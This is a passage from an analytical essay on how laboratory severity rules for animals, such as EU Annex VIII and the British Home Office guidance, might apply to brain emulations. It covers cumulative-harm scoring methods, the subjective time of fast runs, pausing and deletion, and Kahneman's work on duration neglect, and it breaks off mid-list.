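*The Mousing Problem*, a 2026 preprint, makes the much stronger claim that Eon's fly emulation moves the question of digital suffering "from philosophy to empirical measurement". Drawing on three experiments with genetically modified mice, from 1999, 2015 and 2021, it argues that how a brain becomes more intelligent, not intelligence itself, determines its emotional life and capacity for suffering. It also calls for a new moral category, "mousing", for creating, as a mere instrument, something that can suffer and taking no responsibility for the kind of existence it has.

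The preprint is right that an emulation would give researchers data that no one can collect from an animal. They could record every modelled neuron at every moment, repeat the run and remove one connection to see what changed. Eon's fly is a poor starting point because it has almost no internal states. The more basic problem is that researchers cannot use activity to measure pain without independent evidence of how much pain goes with which activity. In people, that evidence comes mostly from what they say, and in mice it comes from behaviour, the effects of painkillers and similarities with the human brain. The three mouse experiments cannot validate a measure for emulations, because they concern living animals whose capacity to suffer was not in question.

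A human emulation could at least answer questions. Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require building one and asking whether it is conscious and in pain. He thought the answers would be philosophically relevant. They would not be decisive, because a faithful emulation of a person in pain would say yes whether or not it felt anything.

A weaker version of the preprint's claim is more plausible. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that rises and falls with pain in living mice, and the emulation reproduces it accurately. If the emulation feels pain in roughly the way a mouse does, the pattern is good evidence of how much pain it feels. A recording could therefore help an assessor choose between mild, moderate and severe in a conditional grade, but it would not show whether the emulation does feel pain that way.

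### Lasting harm that a laboratory can undo

Annex VIII counts lasting harm towards severity, alongside pain, suffering and distress. A destroyed brain region is lasting harm in a mouse because it does not grow back, but a laboratory can restore the region in an emulation by loading an earlier snapshot.

An emulation could suffer lasting harm even if a healthy snapshot of it exists, because the snapshot does nothing for the instance that lived with the damage. Under the peak rule, an animal's recovery does not lower its severity grade, so a simulated lesion should count for as long as an instance is running with it. Whether the harm counts as lasting depends on what happens in that run. If the instance is blind from the lesion until the run ends, the blindness has lasted for the rest of its life, even if that was only an hour.

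Annex VIII classes the breeding of animals with Huntington's disease as severe if researchers expect severe and persistent impairment. In a living mouse, this means months of decline. A laboratory could start an emulation in the final stage of the disease and stop it after ten subjective minutes. The impairment would be severe but not persistent. The definition of the severe category mentions only "severe impairment" of well-being or general condition, so the run would still count as severe, though the impairment would be much shorter than the animal example assumes.

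A laboratory might also save the damaged state as a new snapshot and start all later runs from it, so that each instance is damaged from the outset. British regulation of animals with harmful genetic traits suggests that starting such an instance is itself a procedure that needs a severity grade, even if the researcher does nothing further to it.

### Distress that nobody planned

Emulations could suffer because the model itself is wrong, a fault with no close equivalent in an animal house. A wiring map does not fix the strength of every connection, so modellers would have to adjust many settings by trial and error, and most early versions of a brain would work badly. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes this process in a thought experiment about Emma, an emulation assembled from scans of thousands of human brains. Emma is incoherent at first. After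 the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone who is dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years before she thinks clearly. The numbers are invented, and an emulation based on a single mouse might begin much closer to normal. Still, early versions could experience confusion or fear that no one intended to study, and modellers would discard most of them. Koene (2025) lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the ethical issues on the way to whole brain emulation.

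The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to human infants deliberately engineered with mental disabilities for research. He thought no ethics committee in a democratic country would approve such an experiment. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* also quotes him as saying that the machines would have no political lobby and no representative on an ethics committee. Chomanski reports that Metzinger wants a complete ban on research into artificial consciousness, while Basl prefers milder safeguards. Both worry that an engineering error might cause suffering that researchers never notice.

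Even a well-fitted emulation can have an inadequate simulated body or environment. Brains depend on constant input from a body, and io9's article argues that an emulated brain would not work properly without a simulated body and environment. Nobody knows what an emulated mouse would feel if its whiskers and skin sent no signals. It might feel nothing, or something like numbness or the phantom pain some people have after losing a limb. Sandberg has also raised the possibility that virtual environments are too boring for the minds inside them.

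The animal rules already treat poor surroundings as a source of severity. Under Annex VIII, assessors consider whether a procedure prevents natural behaviour. The annex classes short periods of solitary caging for rats as mild, and prolonged, complete isolation of dogs or monkeys as severe. By analogy, an emulated monkey that spends weeks of subjective time alone in an empty room would be in a severe procedure, even if the researcher only wanted to study its eyesight. Comparing it with an unharmed control would not reveal the problem, because the control would be alone in the same empty room.

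The Home Office distinguishes harms that belong to the procedure from harms that could equally have affected animals outside the study, and this helps to decide which faults count. The first group includes harm from steps that seemed harmless beforehand. A badly fitted model, a missing sense or a bare environment is part of how the researcher built the experiment, so any resulting distress should count. A memory fault that corrupts every program on a shared computer is more like a heating failure in an animal house, which falls in the second group.

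A faulty emulation is harder to grade, because a conditional grade assumes that a comparable animal exists, and no mouse has ever had a brain with randomly mistaken connection strengths. Sandberg's test suggests that an emulation whose activity looks nothing like a mouse's probably lacks a mouse's consciousness, but he also told Ars Technica that software might experience "something even worse than suffering". An assessor would have to guess whether the emulation feels anything and, if so, what. Recording the severity as unknown would be more honest than calling it mild, and stopping the run would be better still. Modellers could also fit circuits separately before joining them, so that fewer faulty versions of a whole brain run awake.

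### Pausing and deletion

The British notes exclude listed methods of humane killing from the severity grade. If a laboratory kills a mouse by one of these methods after a mild experiment, the experiment is still graded mild. According to the notes, other authorised methods should cause no more than mild suffering if staff are competent, but assessors should consider distress from restraint. The European Commission's guidance likewise says that only a living animal can experience lasting harm. The severity scale thus measures what an animal experiences while it is alive and does not count the loss of its life.

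If the same rule applied to emulations, neither pausing nor deleting an instance would change the grade, and there is a good argument for treating the two alike. A paused instance computes nothing, so it does not experience the pause. If the laboratory never restarts it, its experiences are the same as if the laboratory had deleted it at that moment. Computers also constantly interrupt programs to run other tasks, and it would be odd to record each interruption as a harm.

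The opposing argument concerns what the emulation loses. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it permanently ends experience and identity. A pause need not end either. He also described the "partial death" of an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its most recent memories, which he thought seemed less bad than ordinary death. On his account, an instance deleted five minutes after a snapshot loses only those five minutes, but it loses everything if no other copy exists. Cook asks whether an emulation with identical copies is really dead when someone deletes it, but also whether deleting copy after copy respects its dignity. He regards such puzzles as a reason to doubt the premises behind animal rights.

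These losses matter most for human emulations. Bradley and Saad include wrongful destruction among the wrongs that developers could do to them. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's view that if it is wrong to end the life of a biological patient, it is also wrong to end the life of an emulation in the same condition. He recognised that laboratories might then have to maintain many incurable emulated patients at great expense. By the same analogy, researchers could do much more to an emulated mouse, since they routinely kill healthy mice at the end of experiments. It would be consistent to leave deletion out of a mouse's severity grade, as the animal rules do with killing, and to record separately whether any snapshot survives. A human emulation would need protection that a severity scale does not provide.

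Leaving pauses out of the grade also depends on every part of the simulation stopping together. If the simulated body stops before the brain, the emulation may briefly lose all sensation. If the brain pauses while its environment keeps running, the emulation may resume to find that its food or companions have suddenly vanished. Any resulting distress should count toward the grade, much as distress from restraint counts when staff kill an animal.

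Article 14 requires laboratories to minimise an animal's suffering as soon as the procedure has achieved its purpose. Pausing an emulation would let them do this immediately, without handling the subject, and a program could pause it automatically whenever pain-related activity crossed a set limit. But an emulation restarted from the same state will be in the same pain, so the laboratory should add simulated pain relief before restarting it or leave it paused.

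## How is cumulative harm assessed in a living animal?

An assessor can grade a single pinch or operation on an emulated mouse by comparing it with the same event in a living mouse, but most experiments contain many events. A laboratory may inject a mouse every morning for a month, or operate on it again after it recovers. The assessor must then decide whether, for example, thirty mild injections together count as worse than mild. Annex VIII gives no method for this, so officials, veterinarians and welfare scientists have proposed several, all for living animals. Any scheme for emulations would probably start from one of them.

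The methods also differ in how much of an animal's life they count. The Home Office notes on actual severity leave out what happens before a procedure starts and between one use of the animal and the next. RSPCA's *Cumulative severity*, guidance from a British animal welfare charity, covers the animal's whole life, including transport, handling, housing and killing. It describes the actual severity that laboratories report as "just a snapshot of the animal's 'worst day'".

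### Repeated harms within one procedure

According to the Home Office, the effects of repeated steps "are not necessarily cumulative", and the assessor has to judge whether the harm grows with the number of steps. This depends largely on whether the animal recovers between steps. If a mouse still hurts from one injection when it receives the next, a moderate or higher grade will often be right, even though each injection alone would have been mild. If the pain disappears completely each time, the grade can stay mild even after thirty ordinary injections.

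A mouse may also recover fully each time and still find the later injections worse than the earlier ones. This is *sensitisation*, and when it occurs the assessor may add the separate harms together. In experiments on mild stress, an animal that shows evidence of sensitisation to later procedures cannot be graded mild. The opposite is *habituation*, in which the animal gets used to the procedure and each repetition affects it less. Both vary between individuals, so two mice that receive the same injections on the same days may deserve different grades.

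Habituating an animal to a procedure can itself cause harm. Under the British notes, holding an animal still for up to a few hours is generally mild if the animal is well used to it and the training was not stressful, but can be moderate or even severe if the training was stressful. Repeating a procedure can also rule out a mild grade. Inserting a small drug pump under the skin may occasionally be mild, if the animal has pain relief and recovers very quickly, but replacing the pump is generally too traumatic to be mild. A single anaesthetic is normally mild, but repeating it may increase the harm.

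The RSPCA warns against assuming that cumulative severity is rising or falling without expert advice and proper monitoring. It also points out that ordinary events interact with experimental ones. For example, changing a mouse's cage is stressful, and a procedure done before the mouse has recovered may be more severe as a result.

Swiss assessors follow a stricter rule when they weigh harms to an animal's dignity, which Swiss law protects. *The Dignity of Kangal Fish* explains that they class each kind of strain as mild, substantial or severe, and that the greatest single strain decides the result. Mild pain, mild fear and mild suffering together are still mild, and severe strain of one kind outranks substantial strain of every kind. Assessors can't add the classes up because they are ranks, not quantities. The British rule gives assessors more freedom, but they must explain why a set of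 mild harms became moderate.

The British rule also depends on knowing when an animal has recovered. Talbot, Struve and colleagues (2022), in *RELSA*, implanted radio transmitters in the abdomens of 13 mice and tracked their recovery for four weeks. The mice were burrowing normally again after two days. Their heart rate took seven days to return to its starting level, their weight took eight to ten, and their general activity and heart rate variability took fourteen. If a laboratory operated on such a mouse again on the fourth day, an assessor who looked only at burrowing would conclude that it had recovered between operations, while one who looked at its heart rate would conclude that the harms overlapped. The Home Office does not say which measure assessors should use.

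Emulations would allow a more direct test of sensitisation, because two instances can start from the same snapshot. A researcher could give one instance nine injections, then compare its response to a tenth with the other instance's response to its first. The test would work only if the model included the slow changes in the nervous system that cause sensitisation, and it would put a second instance in pain.

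### What repetition and combination do to animals

Few experiments have directly measured whether harms add up. *Summation of behavioral and immunological stress* reports one attempt, in young male mice. The researchers confined some of them for four hours a day for seven days. They injected others on days six and seven with lipopolysaccharide, a bacterial substance that makes the immune system react as if to an infection. Another group got both treatments.

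Each treatment alone raised corticosterone, the main stress hormone in mice, more than eightfold. The combination raised it to at least two and a half times the level that either treatment caused alone. That is more than the sum of the two increases, since two equal increases could at most double the level. All the treated mice also grew far more slowly than untreated ones, and those that got both treatments grew slowest. Grading these mice by the worse of the two treatments would have missed a large part of the effect on their bodies, and even adding the two effects together would have underestimated it.

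But a stress hormone is an uncertain guide to suffering. Wolfensohn, Baumans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* that levels of cortisol, the equivalent hormone in many other species, differ greatly between individuals and change with the time of day. They can also rise without stress or fail to rise with it. The experiment also tested two different harms at once, so it is weaker evidence about thirty repetitions of the same harm. However, the hormone rose repeatedly in the restrained mice, which suggests that they did not get used to restraint within a week.

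Researchers have studied the effects of repetition itself for some procedures. De Vleeschauwer and colleagues base their own severity lists mainly on guidelines and experience, but they mention studies that used measured evidence to grade the severity of repeated anaesthesia.

Hans Selye's twentieth-century theory of stress explains why the same repeated stress can seem harmless for a while and then become dangerous. The body first reacts, in an alarm phase, and then adapts, in a resistance phase. If the stress is severe and continues, the animal may reach exhaustion, when its body can no longer meet the demand, and it may die of ulcers or infections. Biologists call the wear on the body from long adaptation *allostatic load*.

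An animal in the phase of resistance may look as if it has habituated. A drop in visible reactions is therefore weak evidence that a repeated procedure has become less harmful, and the assessor also needs some measure of the strain of adapting. The problem would be bigger in an emulation that left out hormones and the immune system, because it would lack the processes that lead to exhaustion, and the emulated mouse would seem to cope indefinitely.

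### Turning signs of suffering into a number

Some scientists have tried to replace the assessor's overall impression with a calculation. Morton (2023), in *A Model Framework for the Estimation of Animal ‘Suffering’*, proposes scoring how far an animal departs from normal. David Morton, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, treats severity as a combination of intensity and duration, and his scores measure intensity. The assessor chooses a few signs that do not simply repeat one another, and gives each a score from 0 to 4:

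| Score | Meaning | Rise in body temperature | Loss of body weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | up to 0.2°C | up to 5% |
| 1 | mild | 0.2 to 1°C | 5 to 10% |
| 2 | moderate | 1 to 2°C | 10 to 20% |
| 3 | severe | 2 to 3°C | 20 to 30% |
| 4 | worse than severe | over 3°C | over 30% |

Morton invents a drug test with five rats on a low dose and five on a high dose. In the low-dose group, two rats have normal temperatures and three score 1, averaging 0.6. For weight, four rats score 1 and one scores 2, averaging 1.2. The mean of the two averages is 0.9. The high-dose rats average 3.0 for temperature and 3.2 for weight, for a mean of 3.1. Researchers had predicted mild suffering (1) at the low dose and severe suffering (3) at the high dose. Morton concludes that the low-dose group suffered slightly less than predicted and the high-dose group exceeded its limit.

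A group average can hide harm to individual animals. One of the low-dose rats lost between 10 and 20 per cent of its weight, which is moderate on Morton's scale, but the group's result is below mild. Morton recognises that limits must protect each animal, so he applies them to each animal's average over all signs. That average can also mislead, because a rat with a severe fever and a normal weight would score 1.5. Under the peak rule, which takes the highest severity an animal reached, the fever would probably decide the grade.

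The scheme doesn't add up harm over time. Each score describes the animal at one moment, though researchers can compare scores from different days. If an experiment has several phases, such as implanting a monitor, treating the animal and removing the monitor, Morton suggests scoring the severity of each phase separately, but he gives no rule for combining the scores. The method also works poorly for suffering that lasts less than about a day, because weight and similar signs have too little time to change.

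Talbot and colleagues use a different yardstick. Their method, called RELSA (for "relative severity assessment"), compares each animal with a reference group that went through a known procedure. They used the 13 mice with transmitters, because the Directive classes that kind of surgery as moderate. For each sign, such as weight or heart rate, the program calculates how far the animal has moved from its own starting value. It then divides this by the largest change that any reference mouse showed:

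*weight of a sign = change in this animal ÷ largest change in the reference group*

The score for that day is the root mean square of the weights, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This gives large changes more influence than a plain average would.

Suppose the worst-affected reference mice lost 15 per cent of their weight, stopped burrowing completely and had heart rates 50 per cent above normal. Another mouse loses 12 per cent of its weight, burrows 60 per cent less and has a heart rate 50 per cent above normal. Its weights for the three signs are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, and its score is about 0.82. A score of 1 would mean the mouse was as badly affected on every sign as the worst-affected reference mice.

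To compare animals and experiments, Talbot and colleagues take each animal's highest score. This averaged 0.75 in the mice with transmitters and 0.26 in mice that had a similar operation without an implant. Two mice that died of experimentally induced sepsis scored above 2.5. *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models*, which applied RELSA to diseases of the digestive system, notes that taking the maximum follows the European Commission's advice to grade an experiment by the highest distress. Used this way, RELSA applies the peak rule more precisely but still ignores duration. A mouse that reaches 0.75 for a day gets the same result as one that stays there for a week. The daily scores do reflect duration, since the mice with transmitters scored worse than the others for over a week, but taking the maximum discards that information.

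One of the study's comparisons involved combined harms. Some mice drank water containing a chemical that inflames the bowel, and others drank it and also spent an hour a day confined in a tube for ten days. The confined mice had higher maximum scores, but the groups were small, and the estimate for the confined mice was too uncertain to place them in a single severity level.

RELSA's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with a clinical score that staff gave the animals each day. Both scores include weight and a measure of activity, so some of that agreement was guaranteed. RELSA's severity levels come from a clustering algorithm, which sorted the maximum scores into four groups with boundaries at 0.27, 0.59 and 0.79. A different mixture of experiments would have moved those boundaries, and the levels do not correspond to the Directive's categories.

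RELSA can give a score even when some signs are missing, which makes it practical for emulations. In the mice with transmitters, weight alone, burrowing alone and a full set of six signs all gave similar scores on the day of the operation, because the signs tend to worsen together in a living mouse. They might not do so in an emulation whose weight never changes and whose simulated heart has no effect on its brain, so agreement among signs in mice is no reason to trust a single sign in an emulation.

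### Combining stressors and stretches of time

The welfare assessment grid follows an animal more closely over time. Paul Honess and Sarah Wolfensohn proposed an early version in 2010 to assess cumulative suffering in laboratory animals. Assessors use the current version, the Animal Welfare Assessment Grid, to record an animal's physical health, its psychological welfare, the comfort of its environment and the procedures it undergoes, according to a 2025 review by Wolfensohn and her colleagues. Repeating these records over the animal's life shows when its welfare fell and for how long.

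Wolfensohn, Sharpe and colleagues (2015), in *Refinement of welfare through development of a quantitative system*, tested the approach on the records of macaques that British scientists had used to evaluate vaccines. They went back through each animal's file, from its birth in the breeding colony to the experiment, and scored the combined effects of environment, experiments and unplanned events. They wanted to find the events that harmed welfare most, so that staff could change them. The test supports the claim that assessors can fill in such a grid from existing records. The paper treats it as a robust validation, but it is weaker evidence that the scores match a monkey's experience, because nobody can tell from a file how the animal felt.

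Melissa Bateson and Colline Poirier, who study animal behaviour and welfare at Newcastle University, argue in *Can biomarkers of biological age be used to assess cumulative lifetime experience?* (2019) that nobody has tested the assumptions these grids make about how particular events affect an animal or how much each aspect of welfare should count. The weighting matters whenever aspects of welfare change in opposite directions. If a monkey moves to a larger enclosure but loses its companion, its environment improves while its psychological state probably gets worse, so whether the total goes up or down depends on the weights.

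The CSA-Score addresses how to weight combined harms more directly. Helmig and Wenzel (2024), in *A new approach (CSA-Score) to assessing the cumulative overall stress load*, argue that assessors often significantly underestimate severity when harms coincide or recur. They also reject simply adding the harms together. Their score starts from the worst stressor and adds the others at a reduced weight. It separately considers simultaneous stressors, successive stressors, and the animal's baseline load.

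On a scale where 1 is mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe, a mouse might score 2 for recovering from surgery, 1 for living alone and 1 for receiving daily injections. The peak rule gives an overall score of 2. Adding the scores gives 4, which is worse than severe and plainly wrong for a mouse with one moderate problem and two mild ones. If each stressor after the worst counted for a quarter of its score, the total would be 2.5. The quarter is only an illustration, but with this method the result can never fall below the score of the worst stressor, and minor harms raise it by a limited amount.

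The difficulty is setting the weights. Fixed weights would treat every animal alike, whereas the Home Office expects some animals to become sensitised and others to habituate. In the experiment with restraint and lipopolysaccharide, the combined effect on stress hormones was larger than the sum of the separate effects. A method that always counts further stressors at a reduced weight would get such a case wrong. It may still be right more often than the peak rule or plain addition, and comparing its totals with measurements from animals would test this.

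The CSA-Score's baseline would be useful for emulations, because an emulated mouse with no sense of touch, or in an empty environment, may be in a poor state before the experiment begins. An assessor could enter this as a baseline load and add the experiment's harms to it, though the score's developers did not propose this use.

### Looking for the marks a life has left

All these scores require someone to list the harms and decide how much each one counts. A 2013 British review chaired by the neurosurgeon John Pickard, usually called the Pickard review, examined this problem for monkeys used in neuroscience. These monkeys may undergo operations, restraint and years of daily testing. Bateson and Poirier report that the review defined cumulative experience as the sum of all the effects on an animal's health and well-being over its lifetime. It concluded that there is "no mathematical way of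 integrating all positive and negative events".

Bateson and Poirier suggest assessing cumulative experience through an animal's *biological age*, meaning how much damage has accumulated in its cells and organs. This can differ between animals of the same age. One study of New Zealanders aged 38 estimated biological ages from 28 to 61. If bad experiences speed up ageing and good ones slow or partly reverse it, the gap between an animal's biological age and its real age would reflect the combined effect of its experiences, without anyone having to decide how to weigh an operation against a month of loneliness.

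Bateson and Poirier give two reasons why suffering and biological ageing should be correlated. Stress can damage the body directly. Evolution has also made most damaging events unpleasant so that animals avoid them, which means an animal with a lot of damage has usually had many unpleasant experiences. They propose measuring biological age by the length of telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) in white blood cells, or by the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory). They regard both as valid measures of cumulative experience in humans and as promising, but not yet proven, in other vertebrates.

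The method assumes that any harm that matters leaves a lasting mark. Bateson and Poirier acknowledge that an occasional minor stress may raise hormones for an hour or two and cause no permanent change. A mouse could therefore feel many brief pains over its life and have the same biological age as one that felt none. In women, more exercise, better sleep and a healthier diet reduced the cellular damage that followed major stress, so two people with equally hard lives can show different amounts of damage. Biological age also depends on the group that researchers use to define normal ageing.

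The method fails almost completely for emulations. An emulation has no telomeres unless someone simulates them, and it doesn't have to age. Its simulated hippocampus could shrink under prolonged stress if the model includes that process, but a reset would restore it to its earlier size.

An animal's behaviour can also reflect past hardship. *Lifetime Hardship Predicts Repetitive Behavior In Macaques*, by Faunalytics, an organisation that provides research to animal advocates, summarises a recent study of 240 rhesus macaques at two American research centres. The researchers scored each monkey for twelve kinds of hardship, two in its current housing and ten in its past, such as losing its mother in infancy, living alone, or taking part in research. They also watched video recordings for repetitive behaviours such as pacing, rocking and plucking hair. Almost 60 per cent of the monkeys showed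 at least one, and those with higher lifetime hardship scores were significantly more likely to do so.

Hair-plucking was more closely tied to the monkeys' current conditions, while pacing and rocking were more closely tied to their past. At one centre, current housing had little influence, but past hardship still predicted the behaviour. This supports the idea that harm accumulates over a life, and that some of it continues after the conditions that caused it have ended.

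However, the result does not provide a way to measure cumulative harm in an individual monkey. About 40 per cent of the animals showed no repetitive behaviour, and many of these had above-average hardship scores. They may have been more resilient, or reacted in ways the cameras did not capture, such as becoming inactive. The scoring also left out good experiences and gave every kind of hardship the same maximum weight, which, like the grid's weights, had not been tested.

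Few institutions appear to limit the total harm one animal may undergo. In a 2021 survey by Nunamaker and colleagues, 36 per cent of respondents reported a policy on *cumulative endpoints*, rules for when an animal has been through too much and must leave research. A lifetime score is useful to an assessor only if such a rule attaches a consequence to it.

### The same ten days under each method

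This example shows how much the choice of method matters. Two mice each spend ten days in an experiment, and staff score their suffering daily from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Mouse A scores 3 on one day and 0 on the other nine. Mouse B scores 1 every day.

| Method | Animal A | Animal B | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rule | 3 | 1 | only the worst day matters |
| Sum of daily scores | 3 | 10 | one severe day is as bad as three mild days |
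| Average daily score | 0.3 | 1 | the same, and good days dilute bad ones |
| Annex VIII | severe | mild, or moderate if ten days is "long-lasting" | long duration is worth one category |
| Highest RELSA score | higher | lower | changes in the measured signs track suffering |
| Worst day, plus later days at a weight *w* | 3 | 1 + 9*w* | every further day adds the same amount |
| Biological age | older only if that day did lasting damage | older only if the ten days did lasting damage | harm that matters leaves a mark |

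A fared worse under the peak rule, by 3 to 1, and B fared worse under the sum, by 10 to 3. Annex VIII also ranks A as worse, because A's grade is severe and B's would be lower even if it rose to moderate. Under the weighted method, B comes out worse if each of its later days counts for more than two-ninths of its score, or about 0.22, and A does if each counts for less. This version simplifies the CSA-Score by giving every later day the same weight, but any method that counts further harms at a reduced rate has a weight at which the ranking reverses.

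The sum also depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. The scores 0 to 3 put the categories in order, but nothing in the Directive makes severe suffering three times as bad as mild suffering. If a severe day counted as 10, A and B would tie. If it counted as 100, the sum would agree with the peak rule, and B would need a hundred mild days to match A's single severe one. Adding up the days therefore requires deciding how many mild days are as bad as a severe one, and the usual scores set that number at three by accident.

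Cassidy, Treue and colleagues (2024), in *Choice-based severity scale (CSS)*, propose letting laboratory animals choose between conditions and using their preferences to estimate which is worse and by how much. This would replace human guesses about how much worse moderate is than mild with evidence from the animal. It would not settle the case of A and B, because a mouse would have to foresee both ten-day periods to choose between them, and animals often choose without regard to their long-term welfare.

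Scores of 1 on ten days in a row also don't show whether the pain was continuous, which the British rules treat as decisive. The scores could come from ten injections whose pain faded within minutes, or from one wound that never stopped hurting. The Home Office would let an assessor keep the injected mouse at mild, provided it had not become sensitised, but would point towards moderate for the wounded one.

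## How should a run that lasts subjective years be scored?

The two mice in the last comparison were in pain for ten days at most. An emulated mouse could be in pain for years while its experimenters were away for two weeks, and neither the Directive nor the scoring methods for animals cover this case.

A run's length in subjective time follows from its speed ratio:

*subjective time = speed ratio × clock time*

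A mouse emulation run at 50 times real time for 14 days lives through 700 subjective days, or about 1.9 years, which is close to the lifespan of a laboratory mouse. The laboratory can calculate the subjective time exactly by counting the emulation's steps, because each step represents a fixed amount of the brain's time, such as a tenth of a millisecond, whatever the computer's speed.

Subjective time here measures how much neural activity the run has simulated. But philosophers often use "subjective duration" to mean how long an experience feels, and they disagree about whether felt duration matters morally.

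### A fortnight for the laboratory, a lifetime for the mouse

The Directive's severity categories depend on whether pain is "long-lasting", a term lawmakers wrote for animals, whose time passes at the same rate as the laboratory's. An emulation can run faster or slower than that, so its category can depend on whether the assessor measures laboratory time or subjective time. A two-week experiment is ordinary by laboratory standards, but a mouse emulation run fast enough would spend a natural lifetime in it.

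The table converts three of the British Home Office's limits into clock time for a fast run and a slow one, to show how far the two readings differ.

| British guidance for a living animal | Clock time at a speed ratio of 50 | Clock time at a speed ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Licking an injected paw for over 3 hours is usually severe | 3.6 minutes | 30 hours |
| Obvious illness for over 24 hours is usually severe | 29 minutes | 10 days |
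| Recovery from surgery may take up to 4 days and still be moderate | just under 2 hours | 40 days |

The guidance does not mention emulations, but its limits reflect the pace of an animal's body, which is a good reason to apply them in subjective time. A mouse takes a few days to recover from surgery because tissue heals and inflammation subsides at a certain rate, and an emulation that includes these processes runs them in simulated time. If assessors used the laboratory clock, the same injury and recovery could be rated moderate on one computer and severe on a slower one.

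The choice also affects the ban on severe, long-lasting pain that cannot be relieved. At a speed ratio of 50, one clock hour of such pain is more than two subjective days, which a laboratory using its own clock might call brief. Supervision also has to be more frequent. A laboratory that left the emulation alone for a weekend would miss 100 subjective days, and meeting the British standard of a careful examination every 24 hours would require a check at least every 29 minutes.

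Even if duration is measured in subjective time, the four categories cannot describe such a run well, because they would grade 700 days of mild pain the same as one month of it. An assessor who wants to distinguish the two needs a measure that keeps increasing with time.

### Adding up suffering over time

The most carefully argued measure of this kind comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two decision theorists. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, start from how good or bad an experience is at each moment and ask how to get from there to a total for the whole episode. Applied to pain alone, their answer is:

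*total suffering = ∫ v(p(t)) dt*

Here *p(t)* is the intensity of the pain at time *t*, and *v* converts intensity into badness, which is zero when there is no pain. The integral adds up the badness over the whole episode. If the intensity stays constant, doubling the length of the episode doubles the total.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that totals must take this form if, and only if, they meet three conditions:

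- Adding a stretch of time that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment more painful never lowers the total suffering.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a worse part makes the whole episode worse, whatever comes before or after it.

Two common ways of scoring animals each break one of these modest-sounding conditions. An average daily score breaks the first, because adding a painless year to the run lowers the average. The peak rule breaks the third, because a mouse that has one severe day and then 699 days of mild pain gets the same grade as one that has a severe day and then 699 days without pain.

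The proof treats all moments alike, so pain on day 3 counts the same as equal pain on day 650. The total therefore depends only on how long the subject spends at each intensity, not on the order.

The method assumes that the rating of each moment includes every effect of earlier events. If a mouse becomes sensitised and its tenth injection hurts more than its first, the rating for the tenth must be higher. If an assessor rates all ten injections as a fresh mouse would feel them, the total will be too low. *Back to Kahneman* (2024), a critique of the approach, concludes that it may be hard to find episodes that are independent of those around them and whose ratings capture everything relevant. This is hard for a 700-day run, since the early months could change how everything later feels.

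The rating scale must also keep the same meaning throughout. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that this condition probably fails when people compare their experiences as babies and as adults. An emulation that developed from a young mouse into an old one would raise the same difficulty, though one that never aged would at least avoid it.

The largest gap is that the proof shows a suitable function *v* exists but does not identify it. Integrating over time, like adding up daily scores, therefore leaves open how many mild days are as bad as a severe one. It requires the assessor to state a rate of exchange between the two and apply it consistently.

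In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure. The area under the resulting curve would be their happiness. A complete recording of an emulation's brain activity would come closer to Edgeworth's instrument than anything available for animals, though it would not measure pain by itself.

### Why memory neglects duration

People largely ignore duration when they judge their own past pain, a pattern Kahneman calls *duration neglect*. He and the Canadian doctor Donald Redelmeier asked patients at a Toronto hospital to report their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with patients' later overall ratings. The average of the discomfort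 at the worst moment and in the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with those ratings.

The effect is strong enough that extra discomfort can improve a memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than the examination itself. These patients rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and the unpleasantness of the whole experience at 4.4, against 4.9. They were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years.

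Kahneman's team found the same effect with cold water. Thirty-two volunteers each held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one.

These findings don't justify scoring a long run by its worst day, because they concern what people remember, and someone can suffer without remembering it. Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he has no preference between the toasters, but the shock still hurts every time. In Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds*, Kahneman calls confusing an experience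 with the memory of it "a compelling cognitive illusion".

People also seem to reject duration neglect when they notice it. When Kahneman's team asked people to choose between a short and a long episode shown side by side, people almost always preferred the one with less pain. They chose the longer one only when they had to rely on their impressions of each. These experiments therefore don't support the peak rule.

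Duration neglect matters for how assessors collect evidence. In experiments from the 1950s, rats that had received repeated electric shocks showed more fear when the shocks had been stronger, but not when they had been longer. A test of how strongly an emulated mouse avoids the place where it was hurt could therefore miss most of the difference between a day of pain and a year of it. Observers also neglect duration. In the Toronto study, doctors' opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.05). An assessor who skimmed the log of a 700-day run and graded it on a general impression would probably make the same mistake, so it's better to calculate durations from the log.

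All these experiments used short episodes and passive subjects, and they show nothing about how people remember pain that lasts for months. Memory can also add to suffering, for example when a mouse dreads the next injection. In an integrated total, that dread counts at the time the mouse feels it.

### Hours of pain at each intensity

The Welfare Footprint Project, which Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso set up to compare the suffering of farm animals, measures duration without choosing a rate of exchange. Its method reports how many hours an animal spends in pain at each of four intensities:

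- *Annoying* pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time.
- *Hurtful* pain keeps intruding and makes ordinary activities harder, though the animal can still do them.
- *Disabling* pain takes priority over almost everything else the animal might do.
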